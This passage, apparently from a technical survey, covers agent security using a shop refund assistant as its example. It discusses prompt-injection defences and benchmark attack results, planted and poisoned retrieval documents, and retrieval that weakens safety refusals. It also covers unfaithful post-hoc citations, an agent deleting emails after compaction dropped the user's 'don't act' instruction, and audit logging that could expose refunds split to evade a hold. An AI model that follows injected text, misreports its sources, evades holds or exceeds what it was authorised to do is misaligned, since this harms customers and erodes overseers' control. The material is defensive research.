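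CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so a forbidden step may come to light only after a long and expensive run. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planner's program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a set of states and transitions, and a standard verification tool then searches every path for a violation. Adapted from their rule for payments, the refund rule would read

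$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{call\_issue\_refund}\Rightarrow\lnot\,\text{amount\_tainted})$$

where **AG** means "in every state on every path". If the check fails, the planner receives the offending path and can try to repair its program. The method can also cover the order of calls. The shop could require an order lookup before any refund, which its present loop doesn't guarantee. It can even express requirements that something must eventually happen, such as closing a ticket, which a check on individual calls can't do.

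*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had warned that Python's dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection make this kind of analysis difficult. CaMeLoT depends on CaMeL's restricted subset of Python, which excludes some of the difficult constructs. It also assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject a safe program. CaMeL must still check facts that appear only at runtime.

AgentDojo, the main benchmark for these designs, has simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with injections hidden in the data. Odersky and colleagues reprint CaMeL's results for two models.

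| Model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the share of user tasks completed depended heavily on the model. One model completed 1.4% of the travel tasks. The security rules probably don't explain that result, since o4-mini completed 74.3% of them under the same design. The comparison has no undefended runs, so it doesn't show how many more tasks the models would complete without CaMeL.

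### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured this drawback in a related design, Microsoft's FIDES. Its planner chooses one call at a time, as the refund assistant's model does, rather than writing a whole program in advance. If a tool returns text less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, have an isolated reader model examine it, or open it. Opening it makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy engine blocks consequential calls from then on.

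Labels in FIDES combine by a fixed operation, written ⊔:

$$\ell(\text{result})=\ell_1\sqcup\ell_2\sqcup\dots\sqcup\ell_n$$

For trust, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, each label is a set of permitted readers, and ⊔ takes the intersection of these sets. For example, a customer and the shop's staff may read her order, but only the staff may read the shop's fraud notes. An email that draws on both has the label {customer, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}, so a rule can stop `send_email` from sending it to her.

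A planner sometimes needs information from untrusted text to choose its next step. FIDES can restrict the reader's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a reader that sorts a customer's message as a return, a repair or a question gives the planner less than 1.6 bits. That is too little to carry an instruction, though a customer might still get the reader to pick the wrong option. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

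With GPT-4o as the model, the results were as follows. The completion rates come from runs without attacks, averaged over the four environments.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Full protection therefore lowered task completion by about 34 percentage points with this model. The paper's introduction gives the loss from hiding information as only 6.3%, which doesn't match its GPT-4o results. A stronger model reduces the loss. On travel tasks, FIDES with policy checks completed 68% with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o.

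Some of FIDES's failures were by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks these payments because its rules depend on where instructions come from, and a genuine bill comes from the same place as a fraudulent one.

The zero in the table may not hold outside the benchmark. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the benchmark. A shop has to decide which fields to distrust without knowing which ones future attacks will target.

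### Capability tracking in Scala

Odersky and colleagues move the check into a compiler. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes small programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools directly. Access to a file, a network or a payment service takes the form of a value called a capability, and the type of each function records which capabilities it can use. Secret data arrives in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no capabilities at all. Applied to the shop's fraud notes, this would look roughly as follows:

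```scala
val notes = readClassified("fraud_notes.txt")
notes.map(text => text.length)       // compiles; the result stays wrapped
notes.map(text => sendEmail(text))   // the compiler rejects this line
```

If the agent prints the notes, it sees only asterisks, while the user sees the text on their screen. A separate, trusted model can summarize wrapped data, but the summary stays wrapped. The compiler rejects a bad program before it runs, whichever model wrote it.

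In the experiment with the folder of secrets, this protection stopped every leak by both models, including leaks that users had explicitly requested. It didn't reduce useful work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the tasks with the protection and 83.3% without it, though Odersky and colleagues suspect their time and turn limits caused part of this gap. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when writing Scala than when calling tools. On a coding benchmark, the one model they tested did slightly worse when writing Scala.

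TACIT also stopped all but one of the attacks in AgentDojo. In that one, the agent booked the hotel the user had asked for but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended a different hotel. Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT and CaMeL completed a comparable number of tasks. This seems too favorable to TACIT for o4-mini, which completed 53% of workspace tasks with TACIT and 81% with CaMeL, although Gemini did far better on travel tasks with TACIT than with CaMeL.

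They also argue that CaMeL stops tracking a value's labels once the value enters the conversation as ordinary text. FIDES deals with this by labelling the whole conversation, but that blocks many later calls. TACIT keeps secrets out of the agent's conversation, but this protects the shop's refunds less, because untrusted text can still influence the agent, which would hold the capability to issue refunds. The shop would still need a rule on the refund amount.

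### Lies, leaks and adoption

These designs control where data goes and which data can trigger an action. Like the shop's ordinary permission rules, they can't verify a customer's story, so a false report of broken headphones would pass every check. A manipulated reader can also return an empty or misleading summary. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well, but this would rule out many tasks that involve summarizing other people's text.

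Some leaks remain possible. FIDES restricts direct copying of data, but someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may infer something about the secrets that guided its choices. TACIT does not cover timing or what external programs do after the agent starts them. In all these systems, labels must also be stored with the data, because a memory saved without its source could look trustworthy in a later session.

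As of late 2026, adoption of all three designs is best treated as unproven. The evidence for them comes mainly from benchmarks, which don't measure how many products use them. Microsoft has published a tutorial for FIDES, and TACIT is open source but relies on an experimental Scala feature. Claude Code's auto mode applies a limited form of the same separation to its classifier, but the agent that writes the tool calls still reads untrusted text. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that developers leave many safety details unpublished, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a product tracks labels internally.

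### Planted passages

Anyone who can edit a shop's shared policy folder can add a passage to documents the shop might reasonably have marked as trusted, since it wrote them. The refund assistant will treat that passage like any other search result. The passage might contain an instruction, or it might just say that customers may return items within 90 days. In the second case, there is no injection for a filter to detect, and a refund on day 60 would break none of the shop's coded rules.

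Outsiders can plant harmful documents in the document store a model searches, which researchers call corpus poisoning. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) lists several earlier studies in which such documents led to unsafe outputs. A planted passage has an effect only if the search returns it, so a shop that uses such a model can rerun its customers' common queries and check who wrote the passages that come back.

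One way to record this could be with labels like those in FIDES. A label can be the set of people who could have written a piece of text, and text that combines two passages gets the union of their sets. If Ana and Ben can edit the returns policy, and Ben and Carla can edit the page on damaged goods, an answer based on both has the label {Ana, Ben, Carla}. The shop could then require everyone in the set to have authority over refund policy. This would catch a passage planted by an outsider, but not an honest mistake by Ben.

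### Harmless documents and safety behaviour

An and colleagues tested whether retrieval affects safety when nobody has tampered with the documents. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including Llama, Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered once without documents and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, which it was told to use as its only source. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was unsafe. Results were nearly the same in a third setting, where the models could use their own knowledge as well as the paragraphs.

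Retrieval greatly increased unsafe responses in eight of the eleven models. In Llama-3-8B, they rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. An and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the retrieved paragraphs contained harmful answers, as they did for only 5.3% of the questions.

| Model | Unsafe responses, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
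| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe responses much more likely, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, 82% of the unsafe responses came with safe documents. Even one paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to increase the effect. Gemma, an apparent exception, seems to have been safe partly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test.

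In a sample of these cases, the models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. One used a document about how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting it. Others ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added their own knowledge, which they had withheld when asked without documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training includes few prompts that ask a model to summarize sources, so refusals don't carry over well to such prompts, but they did not test this explanation.

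The experiment changed both the documents and the accompanying instruction, so it can't fully separate their effects. It also checked the documents leniently, counting a paragraph as unsafe only if two judging models agreed. All eleven models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small increase shows that the effect can be slight.

The study gives the shop a reason not to rely on safety tests that the provider ran on the model alone, even though the refund assistant is unlikely to get many questions about malware. Such tests can also overstate the risk. When An and colleagues added retrieval, adversarial prompts that had broken a model's safeguards without documents generally failed.

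## Does a citation show where an answer came from?

The refund assistant could cite the shop's documents in its emails to customers, as in "You have 30 days from delivery to return the headphones [1]", where [1] is the shop's returns page. A customer could take the "[1]" to mean that the search returned this page, that the page supports the sentence, or that the model wrote the sentence because of the page.

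The scaffold's log shows whether the search returned the page, and anyone who opens the page can check whether it supports the sentence. Neither check shows whether the page caused the sentence, because the model might have written "30 days" without it. To find that out, someone has to change what the model reads and run the model again.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. If a model answers from memory and then cites a page that happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the text looks the same as it would with a faithful citation.

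### Why the search returned a passage

A log can store the similarity score of each passage as well as its text. In the earlier search for "return window headphones", the returns passage's inner product with the query breaks down as follows:

$$q\cdot d = (2\times 2)+(1\times 2)+(2\times 1)=4+2+2=8$$

Half of the total comes from the first number in each vector, but this explains nothing, because nobody gave that number a meaning. The split is also arbitrary. If software applies the same rotation *U* to every vector, all the similarities stay the same:

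$$(Uq)\cdot(Ud)=q\cdot d$$

One such rotation turns the query into (3, 0, 0) and makes the passage's first number 8/3. The three contributions are then 8, 0 and 0 instead of 4, 2 and 2, but the search returns the same results.

Older keyword formulas such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the query, so a person can see why it ranked highly. When a system compares embedding vectors instead, an auditor can delete a word from the query and recompute the score to see how much that word mattered, but this doesn't explain why the embedding model places two differently worded texts close together.

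The passages a search leaves out can matter as much as those it retrieves. Suppose the shop has a page saying that sale items are not returnable, but the page ranks third and the tool retrieves only two passages. The assistant could then cite a real page that supports its sentence and still give the wrong answer. A log of the retrieved passages would not show the omission, so the auditor would have to rerun the search with a larger *k*.

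### Precision and recall

Two common measures of whether sources support an answer are citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support. Suppose the assistant's email makes five factual claims and attaches one citation to each of four. Three of the four cited pages support their claims.

$$\text{precision}=\frac{3}{4}=75\%\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{3}{5}=60\%$$

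Citations on trivial details can inflate precision. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The model attached two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, which the user had supplied, but none to its answer of three months.

Researchers usually grade citations with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. The score depends on which text the model checks the citations against. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) tested systems that shorten retrieved passages before passing them to the answering model. With one summarizing method, citations had a precision of 0.86 against the summaries but only 0.12 against the original text. The same automated model traced the summaries to their sources and graded the citations, without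 human calibration, so the true gap could be considerably smaller. Still, a customer who follows a citation will normally reach the original page rather than the summary.

### Citations in deployed search tools

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) cites a 2023 audit of generative search engines in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Results from later tests of deployed products vary widely.

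| Test | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTRACE, August 2025 | Three AI search engines | 40–68% citation accuracy |
| DeepTRACE, August 2025 | Gemini's deep research mode | 40.3% citation accuracy |
| DeepResearch Bench, 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 78% citation accuracy |
| DeepResearch Bench, 2025 | Claude with search | 94% citation accuracy |
| DRACO, 2026 | Best system tested | 65% on citation quality |

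The first two rows come from *DeepTRACE* (2025). The others come from a summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), which also notes that DeepResearch Bench assumes the cited web addresses can be retrieved. The tests used different questions and grading methods, so the table can't be used to rank the products, and newer versions may do better. The results do suggest that readers should expect some citations in these tools' reports to fail.

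In a research tool, text often passes through several model instances before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces each unsupported sentence to the instance that introduced the error. Changes based on this analysis improved recall by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that a tool may also cite different sources when a user repeats the same question, so a single run is a weak basis for judging the tool.

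All of these tests measure whether the cited page supports the claim, so a tool that answered every question from memory and then found a supporting page for each claim would get a perfect score.

### Citations attached afterwards

*MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that fixes the answer first, then uses a separate module to pick out the retrieved documents that support it. Without this module, the answers were just as good, but the average number of listed documents rose from 2.31 to 5.00. The shorter list helps readers check the answer, but it is not a record of which documents the model used to produce it.

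A model that writes citations as part of its answer may do something similar without being designed to, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give cited answers, on real search questions with five retrieved passages each.

1. The model answered a question and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase to which the model had attached a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
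3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered document.

| Document that received the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That overstates the result, because the figure measures how often the model cited documents with planted phrases, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment also had no control without planted phrases.

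In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with this comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its context.

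The planted words led the model to cite the altered passage for the claim in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on web text. When the words were removed, the model did not cite that passage for the claim in any of these cases.

Comparing results with and without the planted words mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited all of these passages somewhere in its new answer without the planted words and 79–90% of them with the planted words, so the planted words did not explain the high rate. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim in question, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

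They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None was detectably more faithful than the original, and one was slightly less faithful on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. But all the agents received fixed passages, so the result may not hold when they run their own searches.

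Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation, that a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites one that now contains the words. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. In the Joker example, the model may well have taken the answer from the article on Ledger and then cited the wrong passage.

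van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found something similar inside Llama-3.1-8B. The model's decision to start a citation relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question, and this process could run in parallel with producing the answer. They studied one small model, mainly on questions about single facts.

### Documents that contradict the model's memory

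If a document and the model's training agree, you can't tell from the answer which one the model used. To make them disagree, Abbas and colleagues found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. An answer with the false number must have come from the passages, and they attributed an answer with the original number to memory.

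Qwen2.5-7B answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, but those passages had been edited to give the date as 1866. When asked about the first iPhone, it followed the edited text and gave the date as June 29, 1967. The iPhone date is wrong, but its citation is more faithful because the answer matches the cited text.

| Model | Answers from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
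| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

These models usually followed the passages. When they didn't, the four larger models still attached a citation 89–100% of the time, about as often as when they followed the passages. A citation from a model of this kind is therefore no sign that it used a document. This rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but nobody has run the test on a leading commercial model, so extrapolating would be risky.

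The rates depend on how far the experimenters move the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting a passage that dates the iPhone to 1967 is good judgement, so the experiment partly measures a desirable behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B did better still in about a quarter of cases, reporting the false date from the passages but warning that the source seemed wrong.

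Small oversights can also distort the results. The first version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but left the original dates in their titles, where the model could still read them. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

How much a model should defer to a document depends on who wrote it. If the shop shortens its return window to 14 days, it wants the model to follow the new page, even if the model learned 30 days in training. If an outsider plants a page that says 90 days, the shop wants the model to ignore it. The text alone does not give the model a reliable way to tell these cases apart.

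Abbas and colleagues used four entailment models to try to identify which answers the model gave from memory, but these automated support checks performed at about chance level. They attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with its answer when it answers from memory. This explains ordinary use well, but it doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory. The checkers apparently overlooked wrong dates that a careful reader would have noticed. In ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory agree, even a careful reader would find nothing wrong.

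### Attribution by removal

Another approach is to delete a passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same answer. If *p* is the probability of the answer with all the passages and *p*₋ᵢ the probability without passage *i*, the passage's score is

$$s_i=\log p-\log p_{-i}=\log\frac{p}{p_{-i}}$$

Suppose the customer has opened the box, and the assistant writes "You can return your opened headphones for a full refund [1]", again citing the returns page. The search also returned a page on opened goods, which the assistant did not cite. With invented numbers, the test might give this result:

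| Passage removed | Probability of the sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| Returns page (cited) | 0.72 | log(0.80/0.72) ≈ 0.11 |
| Page on opened goods (not cited) | 0.08 | log(0.80/0.08) ≈ 2.30 |

The sentence depended mostly on a page that the customer never sees. The auditor should leave out the "[1]" when measuring the sentence's probability, because deleting the returns page would make the marker less likely. The test also requires the model's token probabilities with and without the passages, and Abbas and colleagues say that closed frontier models do not expose these probabilities.

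Deleting passages one at a time takes a run of the model for each, which is expensive if the context has hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the cost by deleting random groups of sentences and fitting a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* stays and 0 if it is removed, *p*(*v*) is the probability of the original answer given the remaining sentences, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side can take any value, so it is easier to fit with a linear function than a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. The fitting method, Lasso, sets most weights to zero because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

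Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation this takes or make it more precise. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the one-at-a-time scores with some loss of accuracy, partly by running a smaller model in place of the original. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the fitted model and measures how much the output probabilities change when a sentence is missing.

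In an agent, the immediate source of a sentence may depend on an earlier source. For example, "We have refunded $89" may depend on the result of `issue_refund`, whose amount came from the order record. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces such chains backwards through a conversation. With Qwen2.5-7B and ContextCite's scoring, tracing the chains raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

### Copies and prior knowledge

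Removal gives misleading scores when the same fact appears twice. Suppose the shop's 30-day rule is on both the returns page and the FAQ page. Deleting either one might lower the probability of the answer only from 0.80 to 0.79, a score of about 0.01. Deleting both might lower it to 0.10, a score of about 2.08. Someone who tested the pages separately would conclude that neither mattered.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this in long reports and filings, where a chart and a sentence often give the same figure. In one benchmark, about one in five questions were about a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. In a separate test, the researchers made sure that the model's input included such a copy. Across four models, 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked the marked location but became wrong when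 they masked every known copy.

ContextCite divided the credit among the copies, so the marked location got about a third of the score it would get if the fact appeared only once. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and two of the four models failed a validity check the researchers had set in advance. Masking every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but it can't show which copy the model used.

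The model's weights can also hold a copy of a passage's content, which nobody can delete. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some documents and then placed passages from the same documents in their contexts. The scores from three of four attribution methods shifted downwards after this training. A low score may therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, or that its content is already in the weights. When Trinh and colleagues used the scores to guess whether a passage's content was also in the weights, the best result was 52%, where chance is 50%.

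Abbas and colleagues tried ten methods for identifying which cited answers came from the model's memory. The better ones compared the model's probabilities at the exact word in question, with and without the passages. Given a random answer from memory and a random answer from the passages, these methods rated the one from memory as more suspicious about 79% of the time. Since answers from memory were uncommon, more than half of the warnings would still have been false. The methods also mainly detect whether a fact was already in the model's memory, and a model can still take such a fact from the passages.

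The shop can test its own assistant without access to any probabilities. In a test copy of its documents, it could change 30 days to 17 on every page, including the titles, then ask the assistant about returns. Seventeen is plausible but unlikely as a guess, so an assistant that answers "17 days" is following the documents. If it answers "30 days", it is relying on memory or on a copy that the shop forgot to change, perhaps in the instructions or a tool description. The shop would need to repeat the test with different wordings. The results would show how the assistant handles such questions in general, but they could not prove what produced a particular email last week.

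## What can be reconstructed from the logs after something goes wrong?

When one of the refund assistant's payments goes wrong, the shop can reconstruct that run only from the records its scaffold kept at the time. Suppose the shop's accountant finds two $180 payments from the previous week that no employee approved. The shop would want to know whether both were for the same order, what led to them, and who or what was responsible.

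### Five conditions for an audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor can give a defensible answer only if the record meets five conditions.

| Condition | The auditor's question | What the shop's log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the system do? | Every `issue_refund` call, with its arguments and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Held, rejected and repeated calls, as well as approvals |
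| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the system followed the rule? | The order number, amount and approval status of every refund |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The customer, the versions of the model and code, and any employee involved |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

The condition on context is easy to neglect. The model may have refunded the speakers one at a time from the start, or it may have first written a single $360 refund, which the scaffold held, and then two $180 refunds. The second run looks much more like evasion, but a log of completed payments would be the same for both. Even if the log has a field for held calls, an empty field could mean that nothing was held or that the logging code failed. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of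 each phase, and treat this as an open problem.

Many existing logs fall well short of these conditions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed stored agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The checker caught most of the attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### One missing field

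A rule applied to a log can give three results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the log can't settle the question. Nian and colleagues prove a simple proposition about the third result. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide a rule π, and *S* the recorded steps that could help decide it. If some needed field *f* is missing from every one of those steps, the rule is undecidable (⊥) from the log *L*:

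$$f\in F,\quad f\notin \text{fields}(s)\ \text{for all } s\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(L)=\bot$$

The shop's rule is that refunds on one order may not exceed $200 in total without an employee's approval. Suppose its log records the amount, time and approval status of each refund but omits the order number. Here are three possible logs of unapproved refunds:

| Refunds in the log | Total if they belong to one order | Result |
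|---|---|---|
| $90 and $60 | $150 | Complied |
| $180 and $180 | $360 | Undecidable |
| $250 | $250 | Violated |

Only the accountant's case cannot be decided from the log. The assistant followed the rule if the payments belonged to two orders and broke it if they belonged to one. More records would not help unless they included order numbers. The other two cases can be decided without the missing field, so "needed" has to mean needed to decide the case at hand.

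What can be reconstructed also depends on which records count as the log. The payment provider may have stored the order numbers, or the customer may have mentioned hers in the chat. But these sources are risky to rely on, since a customer can mistype a number and another company may delete its records sooner.

The proposition covers only rules that a program can check, not judgments such as whether a customer deserved her refund.

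### Hash chains and signatures

A useful log entry for one of the refunds might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "evt_0412",
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:22:09Z",
  "session": "chat_7781",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "B-2210", "amount_usd": 180.00 },
  "rule_version": "refund-limit-3",
  "already_refunded_usd": 0.00,
  "decision": "allow",
  "prev_hash": "9f2c41d7"
}
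```

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a longer example that links each tool call to its session, the agent's plan and the permission it used. It also records which version of the policy allowed the call. This matters if the shop has since changed its limit, because the auditor has to apply the rule in force at the time.

The last field protects the log against later changes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a different string, and finding another text with the same string is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it, as *Governed MCP* (2026) describes. If *r*ᵢ is the content of record *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

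$$h_i=H(r_i\,\|\,h_{i-1})$$

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. If someone later changes $180 to $80 in record 412, its hash no longer matches the one in record 413, and a program that checks the chain will find the mismatch.

A person who controls the whole log can get around this by changing record 412 and recomputing every hash after it. They can also delete the most recent records, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Digital signatures make the first method harder. The scaffold signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures.

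Someone at the shop still holds the private key, so signatures alone would not convince a customer who suspects the shop of rewriting its log. *Right to History* (2026) says that protecting against someone with privileged access to the machine, rather than just an untrusted agent, would require running the logging software inside protected hardware. The shop could also deposit the latest hash with an outside party. Shah and Kathrotia describe a research system, Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish such hashes on a public ledger, though its design assumes an honest operator.

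None of these methods can show that a record was true or complete when the scaffold wrote it. If the logging code recorded the wrong amount, the chain preserves the error. An action taken through an unlogged route leaves no gap in the chain.

### A runtime test of logging

Nian and colleagues report a test of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Aegis also writes signed, hash-chained records.

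| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Added delay, median of 1,000 calls | 8.3 ms |
| Added delay, 99th percentile | 23.1 ms |
| Attacks blocked | 48 of 48 |
| Harmless calls wrongly stopped | 1.2% of 500, or 6 calls |

The delay is small compared with the model's response time, which is usually at least a second. Most of the delay probably comes from scanning and transmitting the call, since Shah and Kathrotia cite about 0.05 ms for logging a hash-chained record. A refund that waits for an employee would take much longer.

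The attack result is weaker evidence because the team chose the 48 attacks itself and included several of the researchers who built Aegis. Even if Aegis had caught all 48 attacks in a random sample, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. The harmless calls were ordinary ones, such as database queries and file reads, which may be easier to classify than a customer's unusual request. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not audited a deployed system all the way from its logs to a verdict. The delay is the most useful result because it suggests that speed is not a good reason to omit these records.

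### Instructions lost in compaction

Aegis records tool calls, but a run can go wrong between calls, when the scaffold changes what the model will read next. These changes, which Shah and Kathrotia call state transfers, include adding a tool result to the context, shortening a long conversation, saving a memory and undoing a rejected step. Shah and Kathrotia cite three papers that measured what can be lost or left behind during these transfers.

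*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on an incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails after she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it into a summary. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions.

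The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

In most of these sessions, the user's instruction was no longer in the model's context when it made the deletions, and an auditor needs the summary to find this out. A log of tool calls would contain the deletions and, if it also stored the user's messages, the instruction. An auditor with only that log would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear order.

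The 17% figure that Shah and Kathrotia quote comes from the larger test in the same paper. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions such as these into long conversations and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, 17% did, but the results ranged widely:

- Two simple methods that did not write summaries kept almost none when the instruction came at the start of the conversation.
- GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% in one setting and as few as 6.7% in another.
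- In one set of conversations, retention reached about 90% when the conversation was only 10,000 tokens long.
- Among 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

Many of the test conversations were made by joining separate ones, with an instruction mentioned once at the start, which probably made it easy to lose. The refund assistant's chats are usually short, so compaction may be rare. In a long-running complaint, though, it could still drop a customer's early request, such as "don't refund the case until I've tried it on".

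Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a small model reads each user message and copies any standing instruction into a separate list, which the scaffold adds to the summary. The list contained over 90% of the instructions. On two-option questions about what to do next, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. An auditor can also compare the list with each summary.

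### Memories without their sources

Some agents keep notes from one conversation to the next. Suppose the shop added such a memory, and a customer uploaded a letter from a third party that gave a new email address for her. The assistant might store "The customer's email address is ..." and, a month later, send details of her orders to that address. The note reads as if she had given the shop the address herself, when it came from the third party's letter.

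Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one conversation and from a source with no right to authorize the later action in the other. They ran seven memory-writing prompts, most of them based on existing products, on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained authority that its source didn't have. The exception, a prompt based on the memory system Mem0 with GPT-5.5, stored none of the 350 unauthorized claims, so none could gain authority.

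The problem varies more than the count of 48 suggests. On average, authority was inflated in 17.8% of the unauthorized cases, ranging from 5.2% with GPT-5.5 to 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most unauthorized claims never entered memory, and among those that did, about two thirds gained authority.

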